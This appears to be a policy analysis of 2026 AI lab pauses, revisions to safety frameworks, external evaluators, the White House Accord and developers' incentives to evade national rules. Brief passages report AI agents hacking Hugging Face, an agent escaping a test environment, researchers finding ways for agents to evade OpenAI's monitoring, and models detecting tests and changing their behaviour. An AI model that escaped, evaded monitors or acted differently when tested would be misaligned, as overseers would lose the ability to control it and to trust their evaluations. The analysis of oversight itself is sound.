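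Outsiders can't yet tell how much work Anthropic gave up. The LessWrong commenter Archimedes wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, replied that moving researchers from capability work to safety was a real sacrifice. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help settle this by publishing the original training schedule.

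### Whether the frontier slowed

Released models showed no slowdown by the end of November. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which beat Astra's record of 169 on Epoch AI's capability index by five points. As of September 1, OpenAI was still preparing Astra for release, so the record rose five points in ten weeks or less. The earlier trend would have produced fewer than three points in that time. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the new record.

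Other companies also introduced new models. Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, and the testing company Artificial Analysis counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

The index could not have detected pauses this short. If it rises 14 points a year, stopping all progress for 11 days would reduce the gain by about 0.4 points, and stopping for six weeks would reduce it by about 1.6. The gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 was three times the six-week figure. A company's choice of when to release a model could easily hide a pause of this length.

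Releases also lag well behind decisions about training. If a model takes six months from the start of pretraining to release, one that Anthropic had planned to start in mid-November would have come out in mid-May, and a six-week delay would move its release to about the end of June. Until then, the company can keep releasing improved versions of models it has already pretrained. The effect of OpenAI's pauses might appear sooner, because reinforcement learning happens closer to release, but those pauses were also shorter. So the autumn's releases mostly reflect decisions made before Amodei's first essay, and the middle of 2027 would be a better time to look for a slowdown.

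For the same reason, the releases can't show whether Google, Meta, xAI or Chinese developers postponed any training that autumn. Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt, but that describes the public mood there, not what the labs were doing.

### How long a slowdown could last

Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if they slowed further. In his second essay he wrote that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He had also written that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. By his own figures, the lead is too short to provide all the time he would like unless export controls on chips lengthen it or China also slows down.

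An agreement with China to slow AI development does not look close. Condon reported that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers. But Trump then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful developers can make AI safe.

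Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, and he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. If he is right, voluntary pacing would probably not last even among American companies. In the earlier example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, with a hazard of 8 percent a year, evenly matched firms wait for safety research only if it can catch up within about 2.3 years.

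Commercial pressure also limits slowdowns, but its effect in these cases was less obvious than the race account suggests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about doom. Yet Anthropic's shares rose when he announced the company's delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay was trivial, or that it made a costly accident or a harsh law less likely. AI stocks had fallen after the September calls for an industry-wide slowdown, so shareholders may mind a general slowdown more than a brief delay at one company, though a single day's share price is limited evidence.

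### Antitrust law

Companies that wanted to pause together would also face antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. US courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but treat some as automatically illegal, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

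Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and tells the other developers, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

| Design of the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
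|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still restricts the others |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other | High, because a court might treat it as automatically illegal |
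| Congress requires companies to stop at set thresholds | Mostly removed, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would help a joint pause hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Safety might not be an adequate defense. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company's lawyers may not want to risk years of litigation and triple damages to test this.

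Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. That is true of anything a company does alone, including both of OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay. Antitrust law therefore can't explain why these were so short. But it might help explain why the companies have not announced a joint pause, so the absence of one is not clear evidence that they distrust each other.

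In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing doesn't require a contract. By Felstead's reasoning, real companies that slowed down independently should face less legal risk than companies that signed a contract to do so. But they would need to see each other's progress, and an arrangement to exchange that information might itself look like an agreement.

### How the predictions did

OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in three months, and Anthropic postponed the start of its next model, so the forecast that no one will pause is false. Someone could still defend it by counting only a complete halt to capability research across a company. OpenAI's September pause came closest to that, but it covered only the most capable models. Forecasters should say in advance which kind of pause they mean.

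A narrower forecast is that a company acting alone will pause only briefly, only after an incident, and without its rivals joining in. All three cases were brief, if Anthropic starts pretraining in January as planned. The September pause clearly followed an incident, and the summer pause followed both an incident and a test result that OpenAI's policy listed as a reason to stop. Anthropic's delay fits the prediction about incidents worst, since Amodei denied that any incident caused it. But he had given a rival's incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down in September, so incidents may still have mattered indirectly.

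It is less clear whether restraint spread. No rival is known to have stopped because OpenAI did, and Anthropic said in August that it had no need to. Rivals could reasonably conclude that an escape from OpenAI's test environment was OpenAI's problem to fix. Anthropic's delay came two months after OpenAI's second pause, too late to count as joining it. Dearnaley observed that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about the same amount of time that autumn. If so, Anthropic may have found it easier to wait because its closest competitor had already lost time, but Amodei did not give this as a reason.

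The race account also predicts that a company's restraint will depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's stated condition for resuming concerned only its own safeguards, which fits a pause made out of alarm better than a strategic one. Anthropic delayed without proof that anyone else had slowed down, which went further than its earlier statement required. This counts somewhat against Mowshowitz's conclusion, based on Anthropic's share offering documents, that the company would not pace development unless the whole industry did. But six weeks and a 14-day experiment are small compared with what Amodei wants a law to impose on everyone. Anthropic seems willing to make a small sacrifice alone, but a larger one only if others do too.

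Anthropic's delay fits the pacing model better than the Armstrong model. In mid-November, the best AI systems that Anthropic and OpenAI had released were about equally capable. With a lead that small, the Armstrong model predicts almost no precautions, while the pacing model allows a slowdown. However, this is only one case, and either company may have had a stronger unreleased system.

Dearnaley used a version of Tan's saviour premium to explain why a worried company might still refuse to stop. In his example, AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. The argument works only if the company judges its own carefulness accurately, and every competitor has an incentive to overrate how careful it is.

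Critics have good reasons to suspect self-interest in Amodei's call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made the call. A limit that slowed every company equally could help the leader keep its position. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

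The November announcement partly answers this criticism. Anthropic acted without waiting for a law, as Sacks had demanded, and Amodei announced it after the midterm elections. He also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. He supports a waiting period that would slow Anthropic itself, along with audits that a large company can afford more easily than a small one. But if Lifland is right that the delay sets progress back by only a few days, Anthropic gave up little to show good faith while asking Congress for legislation.

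Amodei has his own theory of why restraint should spread, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can have good effects but argues that Anthropic, by racing toward superintelligence, also pushes its rivals to build it faster. The clearest example so far of a practice spreading is embedded evaluators. Within days of Amodei's commitment to them, Altman promised to adopt them too. A company that embeds evaluators gives up some privacy but doesn't have to give up any of its lead, so their spread is weak evidence that pauses will spread too.

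Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January, which will provide another test. If the company's safeguards still fell short of its standard and it voluntarily waited several more months while OpenAI and Google moved ahead, that would be the strongest evidence yet against the race account of pauses. Starting on time would be less informative, because the safeguards might be ready.

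## The record on safety commitments

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy required it, roughly, to hold back a new model if its security and alignment work had fallen behind. Anthropic then dropped the requirement, giving competition as one of its reasons. No other case so far fits the forecast of eroding commitments as well. In November, however, the company postponed its next model until that work had caught up. Over the same year, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to monitor their systems more closely, publish more about them and let outsiders inspect them.

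### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and it committed Anthropic to pausing development if the safeguards weren't ready. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities advance faster than safety work.

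Version 3.0 removed this commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

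Anthropic makes a strong form of the race argument, claiming that a lone pause could make the world less safe, not just that it would achieve little. In Gan's model, a lab that almost stops by itself still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent. For a lone pause to make the world less safe, the loss of safety research would have to add more risk than the pause removes. That is possible, because Gan leaves out any benefit to other labs from one lab's safety research, but Anthropic offers no estimate.

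Anthropic also conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. So it weakened its promise before any rival had forced it to. Hill and Stein found something similar in structural biology, where the threat of a rival seemed to reduce quality whether or not one appeared.

Company representatives were blunter about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Unless they were an excuse, these statements support the race account more directly than timing could. Anthropic also had a technical reason, having found that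 listing specific controls for future models in advance was too rigid.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal post about the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The October 2024 version, for example, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The post accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replying to the post on LessWrong recalled more than a dozen times when employees had described the policy as binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

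The insider is right about the text, but that makes the original promise less valuable. As the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies, rivals had little reason to slow down in response to a promise Anthropic could rewrite when competition intensified.

### Nine versions in three years

The loss of the pause was one of eight revisions. The table classifies each by whether it asked more or less of Anthropic.

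| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements to a model instead of three; fixed test rules replaced by a general case that a model is far from dangerous; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
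| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral pause; regular risk reports and public safety goals added | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Threshold for automated research reworded; Anthropic notes that it may pause even when no clause requires it | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
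| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons redefined | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regularly cleared staff; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

In its changelog, Anthropic gives technical reasons for most of the smaller changes. It lengthened the interval between full tests because the three-month schedule had left teams too little time to improve their methods. It excluded insiders from the security standard because few employees could steal a model and because the misuse it feared was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's safeguards than from theft.

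These reasons may be sound, but the timing of version 2.2 is awkward. Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The company may have learned something from trying to comply, or it may have found compliance too expensive, and either could have happened without competitors.

The July revision also clarified when Anthropic's strictest conditions apply. They cover a "highly capable" model, one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress probably caused by automated research. Under the clarification, a steady pace does not meet the second criterion, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic's reason is that other factors might keep holding progress back, so the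 trend need not accelerate. But a company could then automate much of its research without triggering the conditions.

### How rival clauses work

Anthropic replaced the pause with three commitments that depend on competitors. They take effect when the company has good evidence about those competitors, and two of them can require a delay.

| Situation when a highly capable model exists or is near | What Anthropic has promised |
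|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors have or will soon have one, and all of them have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Competitors have or will soon have one, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell which situation it is in | Use its best judgment |

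The promise that applies to a leader resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer can take precautions only because it is ahead. But the lead shrinks while the developer waits. If Anthropic were six months ahead of a rival that kept going at the same speed, the clause would lead to a delay of at most about six months, and less if the company stopped considering its lead significant before then.

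Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals suits a coordination problem, since it commits the company to restraint when others show restraint. But the promise is fragile because it applies only if every competitor has strong safeguards. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of having such safeguards. The chance that all four do is about 41 percent. In the other 59 percent of cases, at least one rival falls short, which releases Anthropic from the promise.

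The remaining commitment is to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. Anthropic does not have to delay anything while it makes that effort.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that can reduce its duties when a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's clauses create duties when rivals are careful or far behind. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

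If several companies had such clauses, one careless release could let all the others relax until they were only slightly safer than the careless company. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would judge its own effect and could conclude that it added little risk. The requirement to announce an adjustment is more useful, because it would leave a dated, public record.

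### OpenAI's changing rules

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, dates the original framework to December 18, 2023. That framework limited development and release based on a model's risk and set up a team to assess catastrophic dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 kept this approach but simplified it. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

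The 2025 revision also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and added the rival clause, so it was looser in those respects. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised more detail about its safeguards in separate reports that would inform each decision to release a model. The revision came three weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but rivals release models so often that the timing is weak evidence of competitive pressure.

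In May 2026, OpenAI published another document explaining how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The document also covers "harmful manipulation", which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. The laws seem to have led OpenAI to restore part of what it had voluntarily removed.

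After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. It also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The monitoring checks every token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

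This monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing required. If the extra computing were spread evenly over a ten-week training run, the run would take about twelve weeks on the same chips. A promise to monitor can therefore slow development, though by much less than a promise to stop. There is some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to monitor. When an agent escaped a test environment in September, the alarm went off within 15 minutes, half the target time.

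OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any policy that ties safeguards to known capabilities has this weakness, since a developer can follow it faithfully and still leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A full safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies produce. OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before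 a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI reorganized the staff who assess catastrophic risks in the same summer that it promised stricter assessments.

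### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company said it would hold back development or deployment, or add protocols, if a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it revised the framework to recommend stricter security for some capabilities, but added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Another revision that September tightened the framework by adding harmful manipulation to the list of risks and extending safety reviews to some large-scale uses of AI inside the company.

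In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk it couldn't reduce. A model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the promise might not apply if a competitor had already released a model that enabled the same catastrophe.

xAI published a draft the same month that covered only unspecified future models. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline and published one in August 2025. Among its conditions for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a test called MASK. That is a definite number, which most rival policies lack, but a model could meet it while lying nearly half the time.

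All three companies had more detailed policies at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2024, when none had published one, so "erosion" is a poor description of their record over that period. But two of the three made at least some of their protections depend on what other developers did.

### Whether companies kept their word

A company can have a strong written policy and ignore it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the largest attempt to check the 2023 White House commitments. It scores what 16 companies had disclosed against a rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

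Because the scores depend on public evidence, a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it kept its measures private. Secrecy is more reasonable for security than for most other commitments. OpenAI's high score partly reflects how much it publishes. In a progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the security of its research computers only in general terms, mentioning access controls, attempted break-ins by hired testers and rewards for people who report flaws. Readers cannot tell from these statements whether the measures work.

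In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of the resulting frameworks against 65 criteria from safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Numerical limits on risk and clear thresholds for pausing were among the elements most often missing.

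Those gaps matter because each company sets its own limits for the Seoul promise to stop, so it can keep the promise by setting a vague limit or moving it. Anthropic signed at Seoul but has since declined to promise that it would stop if others did not, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of what it signed. However, a low score in this study shows that a framework is incomplete, not that the company broke it.

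Evidence on testing time is thinner and mostly concerns OpenAI. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups had days to test new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the reports appeared shortly before OpenAI's revised framework. The company's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automated tests can run much faster, so a shorter period doesn't prove that testing got worse. But automation may not replace the time that testers looking for unexpected dangers need to think of new attacks.

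Google also fell behind on disclosure that spring, publishing the first safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly three weeks after releasing the model on March 25. Both cases fit the prediction that competition leads companies to cut back on precautions that delay a release, although neither company said a rival was the cause.

The US government later gave companies a way to allow more time for testing. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order then gave the White House up to 30 days to review frontier models before release, according to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues' *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Taking part is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish its review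 framework, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model must do to pass, or compare one company's review with another's.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic's policy since February has allowed for outside review, but requires it only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. This addresses the problem that Bennett and colleagues found among emissions testers, who were more lenient when customers could easily go elsewhere.

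The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September go further. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently but work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's terms look weaker than those Anthropic gave METR, though OpenAI admitted more organizations.

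Such access can produce uncomfortable findings. Before the embedded program began, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to evade this monitoring. A company that wanted only favorable publicity would have had good reason to refuse them access. Still, both companies can end these arrangements, and it is too early to know whether either would tolerate an evaluator who publicly opposed a major release.

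### The White House Accord

The White House Accord spread some of these practices to more companies. President Trump signed it on September 29, along with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia, including Amodei and Musk. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and quotes its four layers of control:

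| Layer | What each company must do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including their potential for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and prevent them from hacking other systems |
| Internal checking | Give a team the power to make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| External checking | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls |
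| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from all of these groups |

The Accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over the enterprise. The same day, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

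The Accord's four layers mostly repeated what OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing or had promised. OpenAI's board had a safety committee, and Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators two weeks earlier. Rugaber and colleagues also note that companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. The Accord may have added more for Meta and xAI, whose own policies were weaker.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". The four layers don't provide for this, because each company's evaluators report to a committee of its own board. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals can keep each other in check only if they see what the others are doing. An audit whose results stay inside one company might catch a fault there, but it gives competitors no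 assurance about what that company is doing.

Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research center on technology and society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. That may be too strong, since the summer's monitoring and reviews tightened control at OpenAI without any of these. But those measures followed a public disaster, and the Accord gives companies no reason to keep funding them after people forget the disaster.

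### A race to the top?

Amodei's "race to the top" relies mainly on competition for recruits to spread good practices. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

Suppose a safety practice costs a company 1 percent of its revenue each year but attracts researchers worth 2 percent. The company gains by adopting it, and so does a rival that would otherwise lose those researchers. Once every company has adopted the practice, none has an advantage in hiring, but a company that dropped it would start losing staff. If a long pause cost 20 percent of revenue and attracted the same researchers, no company would pause to attract them. So even if Amodei is right about the mechanism, it should spread cheap and visible practices but not expensive ones.

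The record broadly fits that pattern. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. About two months after an essay proposed embedded evaluators, a second company had a program for them. No other company copied Anthropic's promise to pause in a way that clearly applied regardless of what rivals did, and Anthropic has since dropped the promise.

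It is much harder to show that companies adopted these practices because of recruitment. OpenAI credits METR, a nonprofit, with introducing the idea of responsible scaling policies, so METR deserves some of the credit for their spread. Governments asked for frameworks at Seoul, and laws in California and Europe later required similar documents. The use of evaluators spread after a frightening incident, when companies had several reasons to want outside approval. Mowshowitz also worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits.

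The study by Stelling and colleagues suggests that the race to the top is slow. They calculated that a company could score 52 percent by adopting the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks, but the highest actual score was 35 percent. If competition spread good practices quickly, that gap should have been smaller a year and a half after Seoul.

Loopholes have also spread. Within about six months of Anthropic's October 2024 policy, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both published clauses that let them take less careful rivals into account. They may not have copied Anthropic, since each had its own reasons for wanting such a clause. But a company will find it easier to reserve the right to relax its safeguards after seeing a respected competitor do so.

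### From stopping to watching

The popular forecast is half right. Promises to stop have weakened, most clearly at Anthropic, but both Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened their promises to monitor and disclose. The main exception to the weakening is OpenAI's rule for critical capabilities, which in 2026 still required safeguards during development and helped slow work on Astra.

Race models explain the direction of this shift better than its timing. A company that keeps a promise to stop falls behind any rival that keeps going. Reporting takes some staff time, and even OpenAI's monitoring takes only a fifth more computing. The models therefore predict that companies under competitive pressure will prefer monitoring and reporting. But OpenAI tightened its rules after an alarming incident rather than after its lead had grown, and Anthropic loosened its main promise before any rival had done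 what Anthropic feared. Neither change shows that safeguards loosen steadily as AI becomes more capable.

Better disclosure could help rivals trust each other enough to slow down. The July and September incidents showed that a company can't stop a dangerous model in time if nobody is watching it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can see what an organization does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. The 2026 commitments improve the first condition and, through outside reviews, part of the second, but they do little to let an outside body impose consequences. If an evaluator found one of Anthropic's models too dangerous, Anthropic would still decide whether to proceed. When the company's case rests largely on the claim that its models add little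 to the danger from other developers' systems, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, but neither is an outside authority.

Rost also points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behavior, so even evaluators with full access could publish an honest report that was wrong. A promise to stop at a fixed threshold has the same weakness if the threshold depends on a test. But a company is better protected if it has agreed to stop when in doubt than if it has agreed only to describe its doubts.

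Companies have mostly kept the idea of stopping but made it collective. Anthropic still recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety at each dangerous threshold. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed a series of shared limits that no developer would pass before showing that its safeguards are adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors, nearly the same reason Anthropic gave in February. Race models predict this preference for a common rule. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass it.

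## National rules: evasion, relocation, withdrawal or compliance

A common rule has to come from governments, and most of their rules apply only within their own borders. A developer that faces a rule in one country can obey it, break it covertly, withhold its product from that country or move elsewhere. Most race models leave this choice out, but their reasoning implies that a developer is less likely to obey a rule that would delay it when a rival is close, because it then has more to lose from the delay.

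### The compliance condition

Suppose a country requires every developer that sells there to test a new model for a fixed time before releasing it anywhere. Let g be the profit a developer loses in each month of delay and T the number of months. If the developer breaks the rule covertly, it saves gT but has a chance q of getting caught and paying a fine F. If it leaves the market, it saves gT but loses M, the profit it would have made there. It therefore obeys when

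gT ≤ qF and gT ≤ M.

Suppose, for example, that the delay lasts three months and costs the developer $200 million a month, a covert breach carries a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion fine, and the country's market is worth $2 billion to the developer. A covert breach avoids the $600 million delay but adds an expected fine of $100 million, so it leaves the developer $500 million better off than obeying. Leaving the country also avoids the delay but loses the $2 billion market, so it leaves the developer $1.4 billion worse off than obeying. The table shows how these results change with the numbers.

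| Case | Covert breach, compared with obeying | Leaving, compared with obeying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +$500 million | −$1,400 million | Breach |
| Delay costs $1 billion a month | +$2,900 million | +$1,000 million | Breach |
| 70% chance of getting caught | −$100 million | −$1,400 million | Obey |
| 70% chance of getting caught, market worth $300 million | −$100 million | +$300 million | Leave |

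A bigger prize makes every kind of circumvention more attractive, because each month of delay loses the developer more. Better detection discourages covert breach, but in a small market it can lead the developer to leave. A large market discourages leaving, and it also discourages covert breach if the government can shut out a developer it catches. If a developer that was caught lost the $2 billion market as well as paying the fine, breach would stop being profitable at a 20 percent chance of detection instead of 60 percent. Penalties may also include prison for executives and the loss of staff who object, so F may be larger than the official fine.

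None of this requires a race, because a developer with no rivals also loses money while it waits. Suppose $80 million of the $200 million a month is profit the developer would lose even without rivals, and the other $120 million is profit it would lose because customers went to a rival. A three-month delay would then cost $240 million without a rival and $600 million with one.

| Chance of a $1 billion fine | Developer without a rival | Developer with a close rival |
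|---|---|---|
| 10% | Breaches | Breaches |
| 40% | Obeys | Breaches |
| 70% | Obeys | Obeys |

Only the middle row distinguishes the race account from ordinary profit-seeking. Where enforcement is weak, evasion is little evidence of competitive pressure, because a monopolist would evade too. A good test would compare developers that face similar penalties but differ in how close their rivals are.

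The legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of the "Brussels effect" predicts instead that companies will follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere when making separate versions of a product would cost more than applying one strict standard worldwide. This is most plausible for testing and paperwork, because a developer that has tested a model for one government can use the results elsewhere at little extra cost. It is less plausible for a rule that delays only local releases, because the developer can obey it and still launch on time everywhere else.

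### A waiting period that might backfire

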